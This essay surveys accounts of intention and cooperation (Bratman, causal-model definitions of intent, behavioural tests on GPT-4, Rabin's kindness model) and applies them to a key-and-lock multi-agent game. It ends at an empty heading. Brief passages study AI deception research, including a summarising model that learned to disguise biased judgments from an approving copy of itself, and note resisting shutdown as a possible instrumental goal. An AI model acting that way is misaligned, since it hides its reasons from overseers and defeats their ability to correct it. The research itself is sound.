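A P1 that intends P2 to get through may still be helping without cooperating, because P2 might know nothing about it. In *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), an essay later collected in *Faces of Intention* (1999), Bratman described three features of acting together cooperatively:

- Mutual responsiveness: each participant adjusts to what the other intends and does, and knows that the other is doing the same.
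- Commitment to the joint activity: each intends that they do it together, though their reasons may differ.
- Commitment to mutual support: each is prepared to help the other play their part if necessary.

Bratman's examples show why he wanted all three. If two people intend to paint a house together, but one intends to paint it red and the other blue, they need to find plans that fit together. Two singers may perform a duet, each following the other closely, although neither would help if the other lost their place. They sing together intentionally, but Bratman doesn't count the duet as shared cooperative activity because they lack the commitment to mutual support.

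The key-and-lock example would meet these conditions only if P2 held back because it saw P1 heading for the key, P1 hurried because it saw P2 waiting, and both intended that they reach the target together. Each would also have to be ready to help the other past a second obstacle if one appeared. High ICVs for both players would show only that each affects the other's policy, which is also true of two fencers trying to hit each other.

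Critics object that Bratman's account demands too much, because it requires participants to have intentions about each other's intentions and to know that they share them. Deborah Tollefsen argued in 2005 that young children play and work together before they understand other minds well enough to do this. The same worry arises for animals that hunt in groups, and even more for simple artificial agents. Bratman has since presented his conditions as sufficient but not necessary for shared agency. They still describe one demanding kind of cooperation well, but an agent that doesn't meet them may be cooperating in a simpler way.

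### Agents without plans

Ashton points out that an algorithm trained by model-free reinforcement learning, which learns how to act without learning a model of its environment, may not predict the results of its actions at all. Such an agent can reliably step on keys without representing the lock, let alone P2's plan.

Bratman's own work suggests that acting for the sake of an effect takes less than a full intention. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he imagines someone playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The player knows the games are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible, but trying for both is sensible because it improves the chance of hitting one. Bratman argues that the player can't rationally intend to hit each target, since those intentions couldn't both succeed, but still hits a target intentionally if the attempt works.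 The player is guided by a target without having planned to hit it. A simple agent with no plans could likewise be guided towards opening a lock, and we could check this by moving the key.

Evolutionary biologists face the same problem with organisms that may have no intentions, such as bacteria. Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner proposed in 2007 that a behavior is cooperation only if it benefits another individual and natural selection favored it at least partly because of that benefit. An elephant's dung feeds dung beetles, but helping beetles isn't why elephants evolved to produce dung, so the beetles' food is a by-product.

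By analogy, a trained policy's behavior would count as cooperation only if training strengthened it at least partly because it benefited a teammate. West and colleagues did not propose applying the biological definition to machine learning. In the detour case, the behavior counts as cooperation, as expected. Leaving the route puts P1 at a disadvantage, so training strengthens this habit only because P2 then reaches the target more often and the shared reward arrives. In the on-the-way case, the answer depends on the reward. If P1 were rewarded only for its own arrival, P2's benefit would be a by-product. With a shared reward, P2's success also strengthens the habit, so the step counts as cooperation even though P1 would have learned it anyway.

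The advantage of this approach is that researchers can apply it without attributing beliefs or plans to the agent. For example, they could retrain P1 in a version of the game where the key does nothing and see whether P1 still learns to step on the key. If it does not, the effect on the lock explains the habit.

However, a habit's history may not match what the agent is doing now. A policy that learned to step on keys because this helped its teammate may keep doing so in a new game where keys trap the teammate. The habit is still cooperative by the historical standard, but an observer of the new game would see only harm. The analogy also treats the designer's choice of reward like natural selection, although the designer can decide directly that a teammate's success will count toward the reward.

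### Can influence be evidence of intention?

On all these accounts, influence is not necessary for intention. Ashton describes an assassin who fires from so far away that he knows he will probably miss. If he hits his victim, he has killed him with direct intent, because an intended result doesn't have to be likely. If he misses, he was still trying to kill him. Similarly, if P1 makes the detour and the key is jammed, P2's policy doesn't change and P1's ICV for the step is 0, even though P1's aim was the same as if the lock had opened. Duff, in *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, defines intended effects partly by failure. If an intended effect doesn't occur, the action has at least partly failed, whereas the absence of a side effect doesn't affect the action's success.

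Influence is not sufficient either, since an untrained P1 that steps on the key by chance gets the same credit.

The best defense of ICVs is that influence is only evidence of intention. Selmonaj and colleagues claim only that the score partly captures intention, and courts also infer intentions from outward signs. Ashton quotes a trial judge who reminded a jury that they couldn't look into the accused man's mind and had to judge by what he did, what he said and the circumstances.

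This defense is reasonable, but an observation is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent that aims to help P2 steps on the key nine times in ten, wherever the key is. An agent that cares only about its own walk steps on it nine times in ten if the key is on its route, and one time in twenty if it is not. A step on the key is therefore no evidence either way when the key is on the route, but is 18 times as likely to come from the helper when the key is off it. P1 receives 1.06 bits in both cases, so we can't judge the strength of the evidence from the score alone.

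Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, explains why measuring influence more accurately wouldn't solve this. An action's effects occur together, so even knowing all of them doesn't show which ones the agent wanted. Practicing a sport can make people fit and win them medals. To find out whether athletes train for the medals, Compagno suggests barring some of them from competitions and seeing whether they train less. The equivalent test for P1 would be to disconnect the key from the lock, let P1 learn that the key no longer works, and see whether P1 still makes the detour.

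## Can a formal test separate intended effects from side effects?

Compagno's test removes an effect and checks whether the action stops. The intention test instead guarantees the effect and checks whether the agent would still prefer its action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) turned this idea into a definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) revised it in *The Reasons that Agents Act*.

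### Causal models

Both definitions rely on causal models. A causal model describes a situation by variables and by equations that give the value of each variable from the values of its causes. Four variables are enough for the key-and-lock game:

- $A$ is P1's route.
- $L$ is 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it stays closed. It depends on $A$.
- $S$ is 1 if P2 reaches the target and 0 if it doesn't. It depends on $L$ and on chance.
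- $U$ is P1's payoff, which is $10S$ minus the cost of any extra walking.

The model represents chance with variables that nothing else in the model affects. A setting is one complete assignment of values to these variables, so the setting and P1's route together determine everything that happens. Suppose there are ten equally likely settings. P2 reaches the target in nine of them if the lock is open and in four of those nine if it is closed, which matches the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 used so far.

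We guarantee an effect by replacing the equation for its variable with a fixed value. This is an intervention like those in the ICV replay, but on an effect of a move instead of the move itself. With $L$ fixed at 1, P1's route no longer affects the lock, but it still affects how far P1 walks. In the detour layout, going straight to the target then yields 9 instead of 4.

### The two definitions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent assigns probabilities to the settings and a utility to each outcome, and maximizes expected utility. Let $R$ be the set of alternatives with which we compare action $a$. The agent intends to affect the variables in $O$ by doing $a$ if some set $O'$ that includes $O$ satisfies

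$$\mathbb{E}[u(a)] \;\le\; \max_{a' \in R}\; \mathbb{E}\big[u(a') \text{ with } O' \text{ fixed at its values under } a\big]$$

and no smaller part of $O'$ does. In words, some alternative becomes at least as good as $a$ once these effects are guaranteed, and every one of them is needed for that.

In one example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus for an inheritance. The bomb would also kill Sibella, who is having lunch with Rufus. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends Rufus's death. Guaranteeing both deaths would also remove his reason, but guaranteeing Rufus's alone is enough, so Sibella's death is a side effect. If Louis instead gained 50 from each death, he would still have a reason to plant the bomb if one death were guaranteed, but not if both were. He therefore intends both deaths, even though either would have been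 enough to motivate him.

An agent may intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. A surgeon who removes part of a lung to save a patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second step, which identifies the intended outcome as the one with the highest expected utility among those the agent thought possible.

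Ward and colleagues show that this second step can go wrong. They describe an algorithm that recommends videos and gains utility when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the algorithm but one it can't influence. Choosing the best outcome implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch when the user is asleep, but not when its recommendation works.

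Their own definition applies to outcomes in particular settings, and to a whole policy $\pi$ instead of a single action. An agent intentionally causes the outcomes of $O$ in a setting if there are a set of variables $Y$ that includes $O$, a choice of settings $W$ for each variable in $Y$, and an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{\,Y_{\pi|W}}\Big].$$

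The right-hand side is the expected utility of $\hat\pi$ when each variable in $Y$ takes the value it would have had under $\pi$, but only in the settings chosen for that variable. The setting in question must be among those chosen for the variables in $O$, and neither $Y$ nor any choice of settings may include anything unnecessary.

In the detour case, P1 intentionally causes P2's arrival in five of the ten settings, the ones where P2 needs the open lock. In four others, P2 would have arrived anyway, and in the last, P2 doesn't arrive.

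### The four cases

The simplest way to start is to guarantee one effect at a time. The guaranteed effect is the open lock in the first three cases and the closed exits in the fourth. In the late case, P1 doesn't know whether P2 has already chosen. If P1 assigns a 50% chance to P2 still being able to use the lock, the detour has an expected payoff of $10 \times (0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4) - 1 = 5.5$.

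| Case | P1's action | Alternative | Alternative if the effect happens anyway | Did P1 intend the effect? | Credit by peakedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 8 | 4 | 9 | yes | 1.06 |
| On the way | 9 | 3 | 8 | no | 1.06 |
| Late | 5.5 | 4 | 6.5 | yes | 1.06 |
| Blocking | 2 | 4 | 2 | no | 1.06 |

In the detour case, if the lock were going to open anyway, P1 would go straight to the target, which is worth 9, rather than make the detour, which is worth 8. It therefore made the detour in order to open the lock. In the on-the-way case, P1 would step on the key even if the lock were going to open anyway, because stepping on it is worth 9 and the alternative is worth 8. Opening the lock was a welcome side effect, yet peakedness gives P1 the same credit as in the detour case.

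The blocking case fails the test for a different reason. P1 does better by leaving the exits open than by closing them, even if they aren't guaranteed to close anyway, so its action was a mistake that the closed exits can't explain. The result would change if P1 wrongly believed that closing the exits would raise P2's chance to 0.6. P1 would then expect 6 from closing them and 4 from leaving them open, or 6 if they were going to close anyway. It would therefore have intended to close them in order to help P2.

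Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define how much praise an agent deserves for a good outcome. The praise is 0 if the agent didn't intend the outcome. Otherwise it depends on how much the action raised the outcome's probability compared with a default action. It also rises with the sacrifice the action required, unless a less demanding action would have worked equally well. If the default is going straight to the target, P1 raises P2's chance by 0.5 by making the detour, and gets some additional praise for the longer walk. Unlike an ICV, this measure credits an agent's influence only if the agent intended it.

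### Influence is necessary but not sufficient

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Roughly, an actual cause is something without which the outcome wouldn't have happened, possibly with some other facts held fixed. In a standard example, Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands by, ready to throw if she doesn't. The bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw, because Billy would have thrown. But if we hold fixed that Billy didn't throw, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw was an actual cause.

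A related result is that an agent doesn't intentionally cause an outcome in a setting where the outcome would be the same whichever policy the agent chose. If a timer opens the lock whatever P1 does, P1 can't intentionally cause the lock to open.

Influence is necessary for intentionally causing something but not sufficient. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He causes both the payout and the loss of the car but intends only the payout. If the payout were guaranteed, he would leave the garage alone, whereas he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

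In the theorem, influence means influence in the agent's own model, which may be wrong. In another example from both papers, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis caused the death he wanted, but he didn't intend to kill anyone by running over that pedestrian. Similarly, a P1 that doesn't know what the key does can't intend to open the lock.

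The structure of a model is sometimes enough to rule out an intention. Ward and colleagues show that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a chain of causes leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. If P1 were rewarded only for its own arrival, no such chain would run through the lock, and P1 couldn't have intended to open it. Finding a chain doesn't establish an intention, because the model's numerical values may still rule it out. The same condition identifies possible instrumental goals, which are things an agent pursues as a means to something else. For a robot sent to fetch coffee, these could include getting beans or preventing people from switching it off.

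The two definitions differ in the late case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner base an agent's intentions on what it believed before acting, so P1 intended to open the lock even though P2 had already gone another way. This supports Selmonaj and colleagues' view that P1 deserves credit here, but the reason is what P1 expected P2 to do, not how P2's policy would respond if P2 could choose again. If P1 had known that P2 was committed, the detour would have been worth 3 and going straight 4, so a rational P1 wouldn't have made the detour.

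Ward and colleagues' definition implies that P1 didn't intentionally cause P2 to arrive, because the detour made no difference to P2's result in this setting. Taken literally, the definition doesn't even count opening the lock as intentional. An open lock gains P1 nothing in this setting, so the setting is superfluous and drops out of $W$. This is awkward, since P1 went out of its way to open the lock and succeeded. Ward and colleagues hold that their definition makes intent independent of success because it uses the agent's own model. That reply works if P1 never considered that P2 might choose early, but not if P1 allowed for that possibility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is better suited to failed attempts.

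### Which alternatives, and which variables?

Whether an agent intended an effect depends partly on what else we suppose it could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man choosing between two jobs that pay the same. One would impress his girlfriend, which is worth 3 to him, and the other would please his parents, which is worth 2. The pay is worth 5, and the work itself is worth −1. He takes the job that impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If it is the job his parents prefer, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

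The same thing happens to P1. In the on-the-way case, we have so far compared P1's route with walking around the key. Suppose we instead compare it with standing still, which gives P1 a reward of 0 because both players must reach the target. Guaranteeing only the open lock still gives P1 0, guaranteeing only its own arrival gives it 4, and guaranteeing both gives it 9, as much as the route it took. By this comparison, P1 did intend to open the lock, as part of a successful trip, and the on-the-way case no longer differs from the detour case.

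Including too many alternatives can also give the wrong result. Suppose the detour layout has two keys, equally far away, and P1 steps on the left one. Stepping on the right one would have given P1 the same reward. If that alternative is in $R$, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition holds with no effects guaranteed, so by their definition P1 didn't intend to affect anything. Ward and colleagues avoid this result because their definition needs only one suitable alternative, such as going straight to the target.

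Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing an action with doing nothing, with what people expect, or with what society regards as the moral choice. In their example, someone can either save George or save both Tom and Jim but ruin his own new shoes, and he saves George. Comparing his choice with doing nothing shows only that he intended to save George, while comparing it with the moral choice of saving two people shows that he also intended to spare his shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model.

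The result also depends on which variables the model uses. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can pull a lever to send it onto a side track that loops back to the main one. On the loop it will hit a man, whose body will stop it. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting him and another for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, she intends his death. This is the closeness problem, and the formal definition doesn't solve it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose using the single variable if she can't imagine hitting him without killing him.

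A missing variable can also hide an intention. In one example, good grades and a job are each worth 10 to a student, studying is worth −1, and good grades will get her the job. Guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so the job is superfluous in any set that contains the grades. Guaranteeing the job alone isn't enough to stop her studying. By the definition, then, she doesn't intend to get the job. Adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her produces the natural answer, that she does intend to get it.

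### Two sufficient motives

In the on-the-way case, P1 has two reasons to step on the key, each sufficient on its own. The open lock is worth 5 to P1 and the shorter walk is worth 1. If the lock were guaranteed to open, P1 would still step on the key for the shorter walk, even if that saved only 0.01. Guaranteeing one effect at a time can therefore miss a large stake in P2's success because of a tiny saving.

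Both definitions allow for sets of effects, as in the case of Louis and his two victims. Suppose we add a variable for the length of P1's walk. Stepping on the key pays 9, and walking around it pays as follows:

| What happens anyway | Payoff from walking around the key |
|---|---|
| nothing | 3 |
| the lock opens | 8 |
| P1's walk is short | 4 |
| both | 9 |

The alternative is as good as stepping on the key if it has both effects, but not if it has only one. By the full definitions, P1 therefore intended both to open the lock and to save the walk. The "no" in the earlier table is correct only if the model has no separate variable for the walk. Leaving that variable out is hard to justify, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat a similar drawback, the ruined shoes, as an outcome.

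The full definitions still separate some helpers from others. If P1 were rewarded only for its own arrival, guaranteeing the short walk would be enough, and the open lock would be a side effect. With the shared reward, P1 gains from the open lock, and under the definitions that gain is one of its reasons. But an agent can know it will benefit from something without being moved by it. For Bentham, an effect was intended only if the prospect of it helped cause the act. The formal definitions replace that requirement with a calculation about utilities, which makes every foreseen gain a reason for an agent that maximizes expected utility.

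The single-effect test is the stricter of the two for giving credit. It counts an effect only if the agent would have acted differently without it, so it excludes help the agent gave without sacrifice by doing what it would have done anyway.

### What the law counts as intended

Ashton derived twelve criteria from criminal law for defining intent in algorithms. Much of the list fits the formal definitions. The agent must have had a choice and foreseen the result, and the court should judge that foresight by the agent's own model of the world. The criteria differ on side effects, which the formal definitions leave out but the law sometimes counts as obliquely intended.

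By Ashton's definition, an agent obliquely intends a result if it intends something else and is almost certain that the result will follow, either from its action or from the thing it intends. The second condition covers a man who plants a bomb on an aircraft for the insurance money, knowing that it probably won't explode. The passengers' deaths aren't almost certain when he plants it, but they are almost certain if his plan succeeds, so he obliquely intends them. In a companion paper, Ashton shows that counterfactual definitions like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's don't count these deaths as intended. Ward and colleagues say that their definition covers only direct intent.

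Ashton's definition of direct intent is also broad. An agent's aim can be explicit, but it can also be implicit if the agent had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause the result. In the on-the-way case, P1 could have walked around the key and left the lock closed. Under this definition, if P1 knew what the key does, it directly intended to open the lock. Ashton argues that courts reason in this way: someone who chooses to fire a loaded gun at another person's head can hardly deny aiming to harm them. This is sensible for harm, because we expect people to avoid causing it. But as a rule for credit, it would reward any agent that knew it was helping and didn't bother to avoid helping.

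### Testing agents by their behavior

We can write down P1's utilities and beliefs because we invented it. For trained agents, Ward and colleagues define intention by behavior instead. An agent behaviorally intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome makes the agent change its policy, where the guarantee again includes nothing superfluous. They prove that this definition agrees with the one based on beliefs and utilities if the agent finds the best policy in every altered version of its environment and departs from a baseline policy only when this brings a strict gain.

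Few real systems meet those conditions, and the behavioral definition applies to many that don't. A thermostat switches off the heating once the room is warm, so by this definition it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is broad and suggest that it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent.

We could easily run the test on P1 by starting the detour layout with the lock already open and seeing whether P1 goes straight to the target. A P1 that moves at random would behave the same way whether or not the lock starts open, so the test, unlike an ICV, wouldn't credit it with an intention when it steps on the key by chance.

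Ward and colleagues apply their definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must collect a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on such levels kept running to the end even when the experimenters placed the coin directly in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that it didn't intend to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places went for the coin wherever it was and stopped heading for the end, so they did intend to get it.

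This result matters for the utility-based definitions because anyone who used the training reward as the agent's utility would conclude that both kinds of agent intended to get the coin. But placing a coin in front of an agent doesn't guarantee that it gets the coin, because it still has to pick it up. The experiment is closer to moving P1's key and seeing whether P1 follows, which shows what guides the agent. In a stricter test, the agent would start with the coin.

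Suppose we hypothesize that P1 makes the detour to let P2 through. Compagno explains that an experimenter must also rule out other effects as the real aim. P1 might be aiming for a *further* effect, such as the shared reward from P2's arrival, or a *parallel* effect, such as a better view of the grid from the key cell. We can block each of these and see whether P1 still makes the detour. A *mediating* effect, here the opening of the lock, is harder to rule out because blocking it also stops P2. Compagno proposes blocking the supposed aim instead. If we put a wall behind the lock and P1 still makes the detour after learning about the wall, it wanted the lock open for some other reason, such as a bonus for opening locks.

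Experimenters can sometimes use existing records instead of these interventions, for example by comparing games that happened to have a wall behind the lock with games that didn't. They would have to adjust for anything that influences both P1's route and the result, such as the distance to the key. Compagno illustrates the method only with made-up tables.

Testing one effect at a time can miss effects that an agent intends. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, impress her friends and get a tax deduction, none of which would be enough on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3. If we remove one benefit, the other two are still worth 4, so she still gives. If we guarantee her one benefit whether or not she gives, she gets 2 by keeping her money and 3 by giving, so she still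 gives. She changes her mind only if we remove or guarantee at least two. Experimenters would therefore have to test combinations of effects, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional effect. For the CoinRun agents, Ward and colleagues say checking all the relevant sets isn't feasible.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, proposes a measure that avoids this search, called the intention quotient. It shows where an agent's policy lies between the worst and the best possible policies for reaching an outcome:

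$$\rho = \frac{p - p_{\min}}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the outcome under the agent's policy, and the other two are the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could give it. Suppose that P1 could open the lock, go straight to the target or block P2's exits. P2's chances would be 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, so the quotients for P2's arrival would be:

| What P1 does | Intention quotient |
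|---|---|
| opens the lock | 1 |
| goes straight to the target | (0.4 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) ≈ 0.29 |
| blocks the exits | 0 |

The quotient puts blocking at the bottom of the scale, which peakedness can't do. But P1 scores 1 for opening the lock whether or not the key was on its route, because the quotient doesn't include how much effort the action took. And if P2 has already chosen another way and P1 can no longer affect P2's chance, the highest and lowest probabilities are equal and the quotient is undefined.

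A single score of 1 is therefore weak evidence, but scores from several layouts together can be much stronger evidence. A P1 that cares only about its own walk scores 1 when the key is on its route and 0.29 when it isn't, while a helpful P1 scores 1 in both cases. Cano Córdoba likewise adds evidence from counterfactual versions of a situation, to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm.

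### Can behavior reveal a language model's goals?

Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioral test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They gave it a scenario in text, added a sentence saying that some outcome had already happened, and checked whether its answer changed meaningfully.

- When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call emergency services. When the message added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it had intended the user to get medical help.
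- They told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" once. It dropped hints about a yellow fruit, but stopped when the user mentioned a banana. When the user mentioned an apple, it kept trying.
- They then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first tried to get the user to say "monkey", and afterwards went back to "banana", as one would expect if the first word was a means to the second.

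These are single transcripts without success rates, and a model's answers can change with small differences in wording, as Ward and colleagues note.

The last example from Ward and colleagues shows a deeper difficulty. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Guaranteeing that the user had this knowledge changed GPT-4's answer, so by the definition it had intended him to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, in which case it didn't intend to teach him. Or it may have recognized them all along, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful.

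Opening P1's lock before the game starts changes the state of the lock but not P1's reward. With a language model, the sentence that guarantees an outcome is part of the prompt, so it can also change what the model believes and what it is trying to do. A changed answer is therefore not enough to show that the model had been acting for the sake of the outcome.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, found similar ambiguities when they looked for clear examples of language models deceiving people on purpose. Identifying such examples requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, which they consider difficult to establish at best and "possibly underdetermined" at worst for the language models of the time. A goal is underdetermined if the evidence fits another goal, or no goal, equally well.

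A trained reflex can look like intended behavior. Smith and colleagues compare a poker player's bluff with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play outside. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. They also discuss a model trained to summarize loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decides whether to approve them. The training favored applicants of certain nationalities and penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants more critically. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may only have picked up a habit of writing harsher summaries for some applicants.

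A model told to role-play a deceptive character may have no wish to mislead anyone. In the banana experiment, GPT-4 pursued the word only because its instructions told it to. Similarly, if one language model in a team helps another because the prompt says "help your teammate", the credit may belong partly to whoever wrote the prompt.

Smith and colleagues still consider behavior informative. They recommend testing a model in many closely related situations and checking how changes in its apparent beliefs alter what it does. The dog's owner could look skeptical and see whether the dog gives up. In the heart attack example, a tester could tell the model that the user is already in a hospital or that a paramedic is in the room. A model with only a reflex tied to the word "ambulance" would fail some of these variations, while one that intends for the user to get help should adapt to all of them.

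Such variations can separate a reflex from a goal only if the two would produce different behavior in some situation. If they wouldn't, no behavioral test could tell them apart, but an observer who only wanted to predict whether the model will help wouldn't need to. The more practical problem is that a language model's goals may change with the prompt, so a result from one conversation may not show what the same model would intend in another. Smith and colleagues expect beliefs and intentions to be especially hard to attribute in simple conversations, the kind of setting Ward and colleagues used.

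## Does passing up a selfish option show an intention to cooperate?

Testing an agent's intention by experiment means changing its situation, which is often impossible outside a laboratory. So economists have looked for evidence in the choice itself, asking which options a person turned down and what the chosen option left for others. If someone gives away $10 she could have kept, her gift is evidence about her aims in a way that the same payment under a court order isn't.

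### Rabin's kindness function

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, turned this idea into a formula. He started from evidence that people give up money to help those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind, but less readily as the cost rises.

To measure how kind player $i$ is to player $j$, suppose that $i$ expects $j$ to choose $b_j$. Each action open to $i$ then gives $j$ some payoff. Let $\pi_j^h$ be the highest of these payoffs and $\pi_j^{\min}$ the lowest. Let $\pi_j^l$ be the lowest payoff that $j$ gets from a Pareto-efficient choice, meaning one where no other choice would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Rabin calls the average of $\pi_j^h$ and $\pi_j^l$ the equitable payoff, $\pi_j^e$. The kindness of action $a_i$ is

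$$f_i(a_i, b_j) = \frac{\pi_j(a_i, b_j) - \pi_j^e}{\pi_j^h - \pi_j^{\min}},$$

or 0 if $i$ can't affect $j$'s payoff at all. It ranges from −1 to 1/2.

One of his examples is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The number $X$ sets the size of the stakes.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
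| **Player 1 cooperates** | 4X, 4X | 0, 6X |
| **Player 1 defects** | 6X, 0 | X, X |

Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to cooperate. Cooperating gives player 2 a payoff of 4X and defecting gives it 0. Both choices are Pareto-efficient, because each is better for one of the players, so the equitable payoff is 2X. The kindness of cooperating is (4X − 2X)/4X = 1/2, and the kindness of defecting is −1/2.

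In the full model, players care about kindness as well as their own payoffs. Player $i$ maximizes

$$U_i = \pi_i + \tilde f_j\,(1 + f_i),$$

where $\tilde f_j$ is how kind $i$ believes $j$ is being. If both cooperate, player 1's utility is 4X + ½ × 1½ = 4X + 0.75. Defecting against a player who cooperates yields 6X + ½ × ½ = 6X + 0.25. Player 1 therefore prefers to cooperate if X is below 1/4. Mutual defection is stable at any stakes, since each player then has both a selfish and a hostile reason to defect.

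The alternatives matter because Rabin infers motives from what a player could have done. If player 2 can only cooperate, its kindness is 0. Player 1 then has no kindness to return and defects.

Giving something up doesn't always show goodwill, though. In another of his examples, two people would rather go out together than separately, but player 1 prefers the opera and player 2 prefers boxing. If player 2 goes to the boxing match expecting player 1 to be there, its kindness is 0, because it is doing what suits them both. If it goes there expecting player 1 to be at the opera, it gives up a payoff of X to deprive player 1 of 2X, and its kindness is −1. Player 2 takes the same action in both cases, and only its belief about where player 1 will be differs.

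### Kindness when players take turns

*Modelling Kindness* (2018) points out that Rabin's model applies to games in which players' beliefs stay constant. This is a problem when one player sees the other's move before choosing. Suppose player 2 expects player 1 to cooperate and then sees it defect. If player 2's beliefs stayed constant, it would still treat player 1 as kind.

In *A Theory of Sequential Reciprocity* (2004), Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger let players revise their beliefs, and therefore their judgements of kindness, as the game unfolds. They define an equilibrium for this model and prove that one always exists in the games they consider. Jiang and Wu (2019) question the assumption that people always judge kindness by their most recent beliefs, and show with an example that a different updating rule leads to different predictions.

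Taking turns also means the first player may help because it expects a favor in return. Suppose player 1 moves first in the prisoner's dilemma and expects player 2 to copy its move. Cooperating then leads to (4X, 4X) and defecting to (X, X), so player 1 does best for itself by cooperating. Since only cooperating is Pareto-efficient, Rabin's formula gives it a kindness of 0.

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger reach a different answer because they leave a strategy out of the equitable payoff only if it is sure to lead to a Pareto-inferior outcome. Defecting might not, since player 2 could have answered cooperation with defection and left player 1 with nothing. They therefore average 4X and X to get an equitable payoff of 2.5X, so cooperating counts as kind even though player 1 expected to profit from it.

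### Revealed altruism

In *Revealed Altruism*, Cox, Friedman and Sadiraj (2008) built a theory on what an observer can see, without using the players' beliefs. Of the economic theories, it comes closest to crediting an agent for its influence on others' options. The first mover's choice determines the second mover's opportunity set, the payoff combinations the second mover can choose from.

Write $m$ for the second mover's payoff and $y$ for the first mover's. In a working paper from 2005, Cox and colleagues define an opportunity set $G$ as more generous than $F$ if $G$ contains $T(F)$ for some smooth transformation

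$$T(m, y) = (\xi(m), \theta(y)), \quad \xi(0) \ge 0 \ge \theta(0), \quad \xi'(m) \ge 1, \quad 0 \le \theta'(y) \le 1.$$

We can make a set more generous by stretching the second mover's possible payoffs, shrinking the first mover's, or adding new payoff combinations.

In the investment game, for example, two players start with $10 each. The first mover sends some of its money, the experimenter triples it, and the second mover returns as much of the tripled amount as it likes. If the first mover sends $3, the second mover has $19 and can return up to $9. If the first mover sends $9, the second mover has $37 and can return up to $27. The larger transfer offers a more generous set of options, because the second mover could still reach every pair of payoffs available after the smaller transfer by returning the right amount and throwing some money away.

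The theory has two main assumptions about how people respond:

- A more generous choice makes the second mover more altruistic, in the sense that it will give up more of its own payoff to raise the first mover's payoff by one unit.
- The response is stronger if the first mover changed the status quo than if it left things as they were, and weakest if it had no choice.

Cox and colleagues report support for the predictions in data from several games, including the investment game and a market game between two firms. In the market game, one firm decides first how much to produce, and producing less leaves the other firm better opportunities. In a version they designed for new experiments, the first firm chooses between only two outputs, one clearly more generous than the other.

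In the key-and-lock game, this definition avoids the problems with counting options because it ranks sets of options by their payoffs. Opening a dead end adds nothing to what P2 can earn. If the players can also give up part of what they would earn, opening the lock in the detour case is more generous than going straight to the target, and blocking P2's exits is less generous than leaving them open.

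The assumption about the status quo also applies to help that peakedness can't measure. Suppose the lock starts open and P1 could close it but doesn't. P2's policy doesn't change, so P1's credit by peakedness is 0, the same as if P1 couldn't close the lock. Cox and colleagues would expect a kinder response to a P1 that could have closed it than to one that couldn't.

But generosity in this sense is still a kind of influence. A first mover who sends $9 out of affection gives the second mover the same options as one who sends it as an investment.

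### Do people respond to the options that others turned down?

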